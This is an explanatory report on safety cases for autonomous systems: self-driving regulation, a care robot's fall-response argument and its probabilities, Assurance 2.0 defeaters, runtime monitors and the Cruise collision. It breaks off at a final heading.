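The Act requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The draft sets the standard at the same level as these drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought it too low for a machine. Industry replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one.

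There is no single definition of a careful and competent driver. The Dutch vehicle authority takes it to mean a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner. The UN rules also use the careful and competent driver standard, but draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets each manufacturer explain its own approach, without presuming that any approach is better than another.

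The choice can decide whether a collision counts against the vehicle. Suppose a child steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 m/s, and the driver can brake at 8 m/s². With a reaction time of *t* seconds, the driver stops after

$$13.4\,t + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 13.4\,t + 11.2 \text{ metres}$$

A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 21 metres and misses the child, while one who takes 1.5 seconds would need 31 metres to stop and hits the child at about 10 m/s. A manufacturer that assumes a careful driver reacts in 1.5 seconds could therefore argue that the collision was unavoidable, so the safety case should state the reaction time it assumes and the evidence for it.

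The government considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and left it out. Its main reason is that British trials are too small to provide enough data. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles (an invented figure). A fleet that is exactly as safe will drive *m* million miles without one with probability

$$e^{-m/10}$$

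which falls to 5% at about 30 million miles. Even a fleet with a perfect record would need to drive that far to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. Twenty vehicles that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take 30 years.

### Predictability and vulnerable road users

The draft instead has ten principles about behaviour. Under the fifth, vehicles should behave in a way that other road users understand and should signal their intentions clearly. Engineers could prove that a vehicle always indicates before it pulls out, but they would have to test with cyclists whether cyclists understand what the vehicle is about to do. For example, they could stop a video just before the manoeuvre and ask what happens next.

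The seventh principle is that vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. The sixth is that vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". A regulator could use the sixth principle against the imaginary robo-taxis that reduced total injuries but hurt more pedestrians. But the draft does not define "disproportionate", so it is unclear whether a 5% increase would be acceptable.

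The ten principles do not cover the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a person, which the government intends to regulate separately. A company that based its whole safety case on the principles would therefore miss one of the hardest problems.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but argues that they need clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. FeedBagel's news summary, *UK government unveils 10 draft safety principles for self-driving vehicle authorization*, reports that the principles will go to Parliament for approval in 2027.

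### European approval and the public road

The European Union has had rules for approving automated driving systems since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system and to document that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users throughout its lifetime.

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that this process never resolves the main uncertainties before approval. Eriksson starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works: the company may keep it secret, most people lack the training to read it, and machine learning can be too complicated even for experts. Eriksson adds a fourth, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a machine operates in an open physical environment. A regulator could have every line of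 a car's software and still not know how the car will behave near a crowd leaving a football match.

According to Eriksson, the EU regulation limits where a vehicle may drive itself and requires tests of its overall behaviour in chosen scenarios, rather than an examination of how each component works. Testing on public roads and monitoring after sale make it harder to distinguish testing from ordinary use. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the vehicles are on the market, and Eriksson concludes that the public have become subjects in an experiment.

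There is still a good case for approving vehicles first and monitoring them afterwards. Some of the missing facts do not exist before deployment. For example, nobody can measure how pedestrians behave after a year of living with driverless cars until that year has passed, so an earlier proof would have to assume the answer. Waiting would also allow avoidable injuries if the vehicles are safer than people. The British consultation paper cites research by the robo-taxi company Waymo, which found that over 56.7 million miles in the United States, its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers.

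Those results do not fully answer Eriksson, because Waymo could obtain them only by putting the cars on the road. They also concern one company, and a later entrant might do much worse. Pedestrians can hardly avoid the street, so they cannot easily refuse to take part as patients in a drug trial can. Approval with monitoring is easier to defend if the first fleet is small and the regulator can withdraw permission quickly. The safety case should also list what nobody knows at approval, and which groups would suffer if the manufacturer has guessed wrong.

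### The nuclear regulators' joint principles

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators have jointly published principles for AI, including a chapter on human and organisational factors. Abeywickrama and colleagues relate their inspection robot to these principles, which they treat as best practice on modular design, risk management, security and continuous oversight. The principles are advisory, and in Britain the duty to produce a safety case still comes from the plant's licence.

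A site can cite a proof as evidence in that safety case. The chapter on human and organisational factors gives the site a reason to consider more than the robot's software, for instance the crew who would have to retrieve the robot.

### US rulemaking

The United States has no unified federal system for certifying driverless vehicles. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, and states are the main regulators of how companies operate the vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

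US law makes it hard to adopt the UN approach because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, while a safety case depends on judgement about whether an argument is good enough. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not write the UN text into its regulations, although the text may influence what US regulators regard as credible evidence.

NHTSA is planning objective tests instead. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency will seek comments on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and on ways to test them. He wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and hopes to finish before President Trump's current term ends. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement that driverless vehicles have a manual brake pedal.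 Without one, passengers would need another way to stop the vehicle in an emergency.

Safety cases may enter US practice through voluntary guidance. From July 2026 to 31 July 2027, NHTSA is collecting comments on possible chapters of this guidance, including ones on safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and accessible design. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that a standing order already requires companies to promptly report certain crashes involving automated driving.

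### The regimes side by side

The column on proof is an inference from how each regime treats other evidence.

| Regime | Is a safety case required? | Social matters named | What proof could do | What follows deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulations | Yes | Handover to users, other road users, company safety culture | Support single claims, alongside tests | Manufacturers report safety-relevant occurrences |
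| Britain | At type approval, under the UN rules | Predictability, vulnerable road users, risk to each group | Support single claims, alongside tests | The government reports on the fleet every year |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer must document the absence of unreasonable risk | Occupants and other road users | Support the documents, alongside scenario tests | Authorities continue surveillance after sale |
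| Joint nuclear principles | British site licences require one | Human and organisational factors | Serve as evidence in the site's safety case | National nuclear rules decide |
| United States | No federal requirement | Emergency responders, remote staff and accessibility, in possible voluntary guidance | Help manufacturers prepare for tests | Companies report certain crashes |

The same proof could be useful in different ways under these regimes. Suppose engineers prove that a car always stops for a school bus with its stop sign out, provided the camera recognises the sign. An objective US test would give them a precise property to prove, but the car could pass on a clear day without anyone discussing what happens when a tree hides the sign. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer would have to argue that the camera recognises the sign often enough, and an assessor could challenge that argument,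 but the rules set no figure for how often is enough.

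## How do a proof and uncertain facts about people combine into one conclusion?

A care provider considering the ALMI robot, like the assessor of a driverless car, has to decide how often the system must succeed to be acceptable. An argument about the robot's response to a fall has to combine a model checker's true-or-false result, the percentage of falls that the camera spots, and a judgement about whether four minutes is an acceptable wait.

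### The argument for one fall

The top claim could be: *if the user falls and needs help, the robot gets a call through to the care provider within four minutes, unless she refuses, and it does so reliably enough for her to depend on it.* Getting a care worker to the flat would be a separate goal. Eight claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence that the team would need | What the claim rests on |
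|---|---|---|
| The revised fall rule describes the response that people want | A record of the consultation with users, carers and a clinician | Judgement by stakeholders |
| The modelled control software always follows the rule | The model checker's result | Proof |
| The software on the robot behaves like the model | Code generated from the model, and tests on the robot | Trials and engineering review |
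| The robot detects the fall | Staged falls in real homes | Trials |
| The robot understands whether she wants help | Conversations with people like the intended users | Trials |
| The call gets through and somebody answers | Test calls, including some at night | Trials |
| Nothing else can stop the call | A hazard analysis and an independent search for omissions | Judgement by engineers |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The decision of the user and the provider, with the figures they saw | Judgement by stakeholders |

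Only one of the eight rests on proof. The other seven determine whether its result applies to her.

### Adding up the chances of failure

Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful delay can happen in four ways. At each fall, there is a 0.05 chance that the robot misses it, a 0.02 chance that it misreads her answer as a refusal, a 0.01 chance that the call fails, and a 0.01 chance of a software error that the proof did not exclude. The chance of a harmful delay is then at most

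$$0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.09$$

This holds whether or not the causes are independent, because any overlap between them makes the total smaller. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.088. If the rarer failures happen only at falls that the robot misses, the chance is 0.05.

The sum also shows where extra work would help. A better proof that cuts the last term from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the total to 0.081, while halving the number of missed falls lowers it to 0.065. The user would gain more from a second camera than from a better proof, though engineers who are good at verification may prefer to improve the proof.

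Each figure is an average over the falls that the team considered. Suppose a user reasonably wants privacy in the bathroom and keeps the robot out. If one in ten of her falls happens there, the robot will miss at least 10% of her falls however good its camera is, and the 0.05 will be wrong.

### What 150 trials can show

The 0.02 for misread answers could come from trials. Suppose the robot has 150 conversations with people on the floor and never misreads one. If its true error rate were 0.02, the chance of such a clean record would be

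$$(1 - 0.02)^{150} \approx 0.048$$

Since this is just under 5%, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.02. A single misreading would raise the bound to about 0.03. To lower the bound to 0.01, the team would need about 300 trials without a misreading, and to lower it to 0.001, about 3,000.

The bound applies only to people and conditions like those in the trials. Healthy volunteers lying on a mat speak more clearly than a frightened woman with her face against the floor. The trials also have to be independent. If the team tested ten people 15 times each, and the robot always misunderstands certain voices, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 150. If none of the ten people had a problem, the team can conclude only that the robot consistently misunderstands fewer than about 26% of such people.

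Confidence that several bounds all hold is also lower than confidence in each one alone. If the team uses separate 95% bounds for detection, conversation and calls, each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence that all three hold may be only 85%.

Trials can also support a different claim from the one a reader expects. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that raises the alarm for older adults. Its deadline for calling can become shorter as evidence of danger accumulates, but never longer. The robot behaved as intended in all 105 automated trials and all 25 staged physical ones. Twenty-five trials without a failure only support an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate, and they test whether the robot follows its policy once it has the evidence. The researchers leave detection accuracy, false alarms and evaluation with older adults to future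 work. In the ALMI argument, such trials would support the claim that the software behaves like the model, but not the claim that the robot detects falls.

### Software that may have no faults

The 0.01 for software errors is a different kind of number from the other three because a fault is either in the program or not, whereas a robot may detect one fall and miss the next. Suppose 1,000 homes have the same robot, each user falls once a year, and there is a 1% chance that the program contains a fault that stops every call. The expected loss is ten calls a year, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

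Rushby and another computer scientist, Bev Littlewood, therefore proposed estimating the probability that a program is perfect, meaning it has no faults that matter. This suits formal verification, which aims to show that a program never fails in a certain way, rather than that it rarely does. The estimate is a degree of belief, because a single program is either perfect or not, so there is no frequency to count.

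They used the idea for systems with a backup. Suppose the main program fails at one fall in 100, and there is a 1% probability that the backup contains any fault. Then the chance that both fail at a given fall is at most

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

Engineers can't multiply two failure rates like this if the same situation can cause both failures, as with the remote operator. But a backup without faults works in every situation. For the care robot, the backup could be a simple timer that places the call three minutes after a detected fall unless she has refused. The timer would be small enough to verify thoroughly, though it couldn't help with a fall that the robot never detected.

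Confidence that a program has no faults also makes testing more informative. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this to airliners, where a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion hours. Without other information, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for as long again, so showing that an airliner meets this target by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. In practice, engineers have good reason to believe before testing that the software contains few or no critical faults.

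Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use that prior confidence without assuming too much. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the program is perfect. The method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 1 − *p*. If *x* is the chance that a faulty program would get through the tests, then after the tests the probability of no failure in a further period *k* times as long is

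$$\frac{p + (1-p)\,x^{k+1}}{p + (1-p)\,x}$$

and the method uses whichever value of *x* makes this smallest. The table shows the results after 150 falls without a software failure.

| Confidence before testing that the program is perfect | No failure in the next 150 falls | No failure in the next 1,500 falls |
|---|---|---|
| No information | About 50% | About 9% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
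| 95% | At least 98.7% | At least 96.4% |

In the bottom row, a team that is 95% sure the program is perfect is already at least 95% sure that it will never fail, and 150 test falls without a failure raise that only slightly. The conclusion depends mainly on whether the 95% is justified.

A proof helps to justify the conclusion, but only for the rule that the engineers verified. A program could have followed the original ALMI fall rule perfectly and still left an unconscious woman on the floor. Trials would have missed the problem too if the testers had judged them by the same rule.

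*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how much this can matter in an example with made-up probabilities. It uses a Bayesian network, which can represent that the software and the standard for judging its tests come from the same specification. In the example, incorrect software passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because that standard is unreliable. The figure falls to 13% if the team first checks that the specification is easy to test against. An ALMI team could get some of the same benefit by asking a carer who has never read the rule to judge the staged falls.

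### Looking for reasons to doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, relies mainly on logic and criticism and uses probabilities secondarily. Each step of the argument has to be strictly logical, so if a claim follows only under some further condition, the team writes that condition down as a side-claim. "Nothing else can stop the call" is a side-claim in the ALMI argument, because the other claims don't support the conclusion without it. The team then looks for defeaters and records how it dealt with each. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, makes these records part of the assurance case. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, one where the team is confident that no credible remaining doubt would change the decision.

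*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a fall that the camera missed. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because all the volunteers were under 40. An undercutting defeater challenges the step from evidence to claim. For example, even if the robot understands everyone in a quiet laboratory, it may not understand someone with the television on.

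Calinescu and colleagues' own account of the ALMI robot contains a serious defeater. They revised the fall rule so that the robot calls for help when the person does not respond. But the guardrail they describe still blocks any call made without the person's assent unless something more urgent applies, and it does not check whether the person is responsive. An unconscious person can't assent, so a guardrail built to that description would block the call, even if a model checker had verified the rest of the software. The passage is short and may just be loosely worded, but a programmer could implement it as written.

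If one user in ten is unresponsive after a fall (another invented figure), this error adds 0.10 to the chance of a harmful delay and raises the bound from 0.09 to 0.19. A careful reader can find the error in a few minutes, and finding it is worth about ten times as much as the better proof.

Somebody has to record such a discovery so that it isn't lost. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this purpose. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good records, such as where a doubt came from, what it assumes and what risk remains after the remedy. The card groups these under six questions. For the guardrail, it might read:

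| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The guardrail may block a call for an unresponsive user. This challenges the claim that the software on the robot follows the revised rule. |
| Why? | The written description requires assent and does not mention responsiveness. The result could be fatal. |
| Who? | A reviewer with experience of care work, who did not help to write the rule |
| When? | Whenever the user is unconscious after a fall |
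| Where? | In the guardrail, which the verified model does not include |
| How? | Add the missing condition, include the guardrail in the model, repeat the check and stage a fall with no reply. The robot may still mistake the television for her voice. |

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a drone's collision avoidance and on a circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more. The drone's safety argument depended on several sensors making up for each other's mistakes, and its card includes the useful objection that combining badly calibrated sensors can make their shared errors worse. But a fully completed card can still contain a remedy that doesn't fit the problem. The remedy on this one keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would do nothing about the radar clutter that the card also lists as a cause.

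The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many trivial doubts, resolves them all and leaves out the serious ones. They have not yet tested the cards with users.

Hacking would be especially effective if the team measured its progress by counting. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such measure, Baconian probability, which is written "9|10" if the team has resolved nine of ten defeaters. The measure doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and 9|10 is a poor result if the unresolved one is the guardrail.

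Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a team to accept a doubt if its risk is small enough, but they also consider how doubts accumulate. Ten minor warnings from a program that analyses code might be acceptable, while 100 might not.

### Can confidence itself be a number?

The 0.09 is the chance of a harmful delay if the argument is right. A decision-maker may also want to know how likely the argument is to be right. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for part of a safety case about an AI system that criminals might use for cyberattacks. The claim was that within seven days of a new type of attack, the company would detect it, update the safety case and take the AI system offline.

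They used two methods from Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the confidence in each part, and the other adds up the doubts. With confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for the three steps, and some further doubt about the side-claims, multiplication gave about 20% for the whole. Adding the doubts gave zero. To reach 95%, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, since

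$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

This was only part of a larger case. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events. They also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate probabilities. This makes the process easier to reproduce, but a panel can repeat the same mistake.

Later in 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use, because both give very low results for almost any large argument. They now choose a calculation according to how the claims are related:

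- If the claims are successive steps, the team multiplies, using the confidence in each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. This suits both the AI company's three steps and the care robot, which has to detect the fall, understand the user and place the call.
- If the claims cover separate situations, such as different hazards, the team takes an average weighted by their importance.
- If the claims are independent reasons for the same conclusion, the team multiplies the doubts. Doubts of 5% about testing and 10% about code analysis become 0.5%.

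The last calculation can still give odd results. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the team is only 90% sure that the two kinds of evidence are independent. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. But if the evidence turns out not to be independent, the tests have not become any worse. Counting both possibilities gives

$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 \approx 0.99$$

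The published figure is conservative, but a manager comparing the two options would wrongly conclude that the second kind of evidence had done harm.

Graydon and a NASA colleague, Michael Holloway, had found more serious problems in 2017, when they examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. They varied the examples that the methods' inventors had published, and every method could produce an implausible result. In one example, safety depended on a complete list of hazards, yet reducing confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In other examples, many strong claims masked a single very weak one. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

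Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is not vulnerable to these examples because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. Reviewers would reject an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete before anyone calculated confidence in it. Graydon and Holloway also showed that splitting a claim into smaller ones can change the average confidence. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence.

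The first reply works for obviously weak claims, but it is less convincing when reviewers decide to accept a claim in which they have 70% confidence. The second depends on assessors lowering their figures when they split a claim, which the formula does not make them do. Graydon and Holloway asked for validation that would compare the calculated confidence with what happened to real systems, and avoiding known counterexamples does not provide that.

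People who work with safety cases are also sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of these methods and one had a positive view. But vague words can mislead as well as numbers, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

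A rough number is most useful for comparing options. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

$$R = P_{ok} \times R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok}) \times R_{\neg ok}$$

Bloomfield (2024) uses the same formula for nuclear safety software, but warns against treating confidence as one-dimensional. For the care robot, suppose the risk of a harmful delay after a fall is 0.09 if the argument is right and, at worst, 1 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is at most about 0.14. The better proof lowers that limit to 0.13. Raising confidence in the argument to 99%, for instance by having outsiders look for defeaters, lowers it to 0.10. The exact figures are unreliable, but moderate changes to them probably wouldn't change which improvement lowers the limit more.

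### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

An organisation can produce a detailed safety case without learning anything from it. The Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in 2006 had one. Haddon-Cave's review found that those involved already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and that writing the safety case became a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues accept that this can happen when an organisation adopts the document without the way of thinking behind it.

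Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a more general concern in 2011 that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias can affect honest and careful people. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

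Assurance 2.0 is partly an answer to this concern. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how teams can write a counterclaim, such as "the robot leaves an injured woman on the floor", and build the best case for it. Outsiders may do this better than the designers. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is a single anecdote, and a team can also search for counterclaims half-heartedly. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) still lists confirmation bias among the method's unsolved problems.

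Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that critics point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because governments often introduced safety cases after a disaster, together with new inspectors and equipment. Other methods can also achieve a good safety record. Airliner software has one, and its makers normally follow DO-178C, a standard with 71 objectives for the most critical software, instead of writing a safety case.

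Defenders answer that the main benefit is a habit of thinking about safety openly and continually, which a paper exercise lacks. They can also argue that new technology leaves little alternative. Chen and colleagues point out that cars driven by a single AI model do not yet have enough validated standards to rely on those alone. That is a good reason to require some kind of argument, but it does not show that the argument will be sound. The claim about habits of thought is hard to test, because after any accident a defender can say that the company had the wrong attitude.

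Researchers could test the narrower claim that safety cases help people notice the mistakes that cause accidents. They could plant known errors in the documents for several robots, such as a guardrail that doesn't account for unconscious people. They would give some reviewers the documents with a safety case and others the documents alone, then count how many errors each group found in the same time. The results would not show whether safety cases prevent accidents.

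## How is the argument kept true after deployment?

A safety case that was sound when reviewers approved it can be wrong a year later because the hospital has opened the ward to families or the care provider has cut its night shift. Engineers can often check a physical assumption by building a runtime monitor into the machine, which is a component that tests during operation whether a property or an assumption still holds. Checks on assumptions about people usually need information from outside the machine as well.

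### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a way to derive monitors from a proof, using KeYmaera X, the prover behind the ACAS X theorem. Their running example is a water tank. A controller sets the flow *f* into the tank at least once every ε seconds, with negative values for draining, and the water level *x* must never exceed the maximum *m*. The proof shows that the tank won't overflow if the controller always chooses

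$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}$$

and if the level changes only through the chosen flow.

ModelPlex monitors check whether each step that the sensors record is one that the model allows. If a monitor only checked that the tank's level was below the maximum, the tank would already have overflowed by the time it raised an alarm. Checking a step directly against the model involves differential equations, which take too long to solve while the machine is running. The prover therefore works out a simple arithmetic condition in advance and proves that any step meeting it fits the model. The machine then only has to insert its sensor readings into this condition.

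There are three kinds of monitor. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9, and has a controller that acts every 2 seconds (these figures are invented).

- The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect. The proof allows at most (10 − 9) / 2 = 0.5 litres a second. If the controller asks for 0.8, the monitor substitutes a safe action, such as closing the valve.
- The model monitor compares the new water level with the predicted one. After 2 seconds at 0.5 litres a second, the model predicts 10 litres. A reading of 10.2 shows that something outside the model, perhaps a faulty valve, is adding water. The tank has already overflowed.
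- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in advance. If the flow can be wrong by up to 0.1 litres a second, the level could reach 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 10.2 litres, so the monitor rejects 0.5 and accepts at most 0.4.

The controller can be any program, even an unverified one, because the monitor checks its commands. In this respect the monitor resembles the enforcer that overrode a rehabilitation robot's plans. But the engineers must supply the 0.1, and Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible if reality can differ from the model without limit. If the model monitor raises frequent alarms, the engineers should revise the model.

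*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) later extended the method to machines that can measure only part of their own state. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) carried the proof through to the program that runs on the robot, and tried this on ordinary commercial robot hardware. The monitors still have to check that the model matches the physical environment.

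### A monitor for the hospital ward

The proof about the medicine robot assumes that nobody approaches it faster than 1.6 m/s. The robot can check this by comparing a person's successive positions. A child running at 3 m/s moves 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second, when the limit is 16.

If the robot first detects the child at 2 metres, the alarm is correct but comes too late for the robot to stop. The robot can still use the alarm to protect the next child by halving its speed for the rest of visiting hours.

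The robot needs an earlier warning to protect the first child. Suppose a longer-range sensor detects the child at 6 metres. The child and the robot approach each other at 4 m/s, so the gap shrinks to 2 metres in one second. Of that second, the robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and 0.25 seconds to slow to half speed, at which it can stop in time.

Neither monitor helps if the sensors miss a child. The robot has no speed to measure, so anyone reading its log would probably conclude that the assumption held. The engineers would learn more from the hospital's notice about new visiting rules, but someone has to send it to them.

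### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to use safety performance indicators to track whether the claims in their safety cases still hold. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains that an indicator combines a measurement, a threshold and a claim. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false. Cornering smoothness is worth measuring for passengers' comfort, but it isn't a safety performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

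For the care robot, the claim would be that an emergency call gets through and somebody answers. The measurement could be the share of these calls that somebody answers within a minute, with a threshold of 99%.

A runtime monitor can act immediately on a single machine, whereas some indicators are meaningful only across a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. One incident doesn't disprove the claim, since it may be the one the safety case allowed for.

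Suppose a fleet drives 100 million kilometres a year and exactly meets that limit. It will still have at least one incident in 63% of years. If the company investigates only after three incidents in a year, it will have a false alarm in about 8% of years. But a fleet that is three times as dangerous as the safety case allows will have fewer than three incidents in 42% of years, so the company won't investigate in those years.

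Counts of past harm are called lagging indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, report that UL 4600 requires companies to use leading indicators as well, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Examples include pedestrians whom one sensor failed to detect and emergency systems that activated unexpectedly.

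Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. The care provider, for example, could meet the 99% target with a recorded message. The researchers therefore suggest adding indicators that check the other indicators. One flags any loss that occurs without a warning from the indicators lower in the argument, because such a loss shows that the set has a gap. The researchers also ask whether a company can respond quickly enough. Its options range from lowering speeds to shrinking the operating area to grounding the whole fleet.

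*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) includes indicators for a company's operations and safety culture. Wagner and Carlan want every indicator to be within its threshold at launch, but admit that there is too little data at that stage for much confidence. The first months of service are therefore partly a test of the safety case.

### Reopening a claim

After an alarm, somebody has to work out which parts of the safety case it affects. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a scheme for this, using labels on the goals in a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram:

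1. Each goal that depends on an assumption carries the identifier of the monitor that checks it. Some goals also carry a confidence threshold, such as 0.95.
2. If the assumption fails, or confidence falls below the threshold, the goal reopens and the monitor's log is attached to it.
3. Engineers collect the logs, incident reports and changes to the system, and classify the affected goals as valid, invalid or uncertain.
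4. They choose a repair for each invalid or uncertain goal, which may be a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. They set the order according to the cost of the new evidence and how critical the goal is to safety.
5. When the new evidence is ready, the goal closes under a new version number.

Suppose the nuclear inspection robot takes critical readings on 6 of its first 100 moves. Its published model assumes at most a 2% chance of a critical reading per move. If that were right, the chance of six or more in 100 moves would be less than 2%. The monitor therefore reopens the goals in the safety argument that rely on the 2% limit. An engineer can change the limit and rerun the model checker in minutes.

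More critical readings also make the robot stop more often in places where somebody has to fetch it. The goal about the recovery crew's radiation dose is more critical, but new evidence for it might take a week of drills and measurements. The scheme considers both effort and criticality but doesn't specify how to weigh them, so a busy team could repair all the easiest goals first. The crew's goal will also stay closed unless somebody has linked it to the radiation log.

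Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time phase, which includes their tool PRISM2GSN. The runtime monitors, confidence scores and automated help with repairs are future work, so nobody has tested whether the right goals would reopen. The planned monitors would check assumptions about sensor data and control loops, so they would not reopen any goals if the site cut its recovery crew from three people to one.

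### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) later sent a California regulator an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

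Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her, and it would have had to start braking at that moment to avoid her. Its software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan and checked whether either would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would collide with each other.

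Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Just before the impact, the taxi's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she was beside the car. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. A map error kept it from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane. The taxi set off again within a tenth of a second and reached 7.7 miles per hour.

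The failed assumption about people was that anyone the taxi had hit at the side would be clear of it when it moved. The monitor that eventually stopped the taxi was one for vehicle faults. It compared the wheel speeds and detected that the left rear wheel was out of step with the others. This triggered a stop 5.8 seconds after the impact, when the taxi had already been moving for four seconds.

A monitor designed to protect people could have prevented the dragging. The software last classified the pedestrian correctly about 0.3 seconds before the impact, and her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. A monitor could therefore keep a car still after any collision until the software has accounted for everyone it was tracking before it. Such a monitor would sometimes leave a car blocking the road unnecessarily, and the safety case would have to weigh that against the danger of moving.

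This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, so a count of past injuries would have given no warning. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### What Cruise told its regulators

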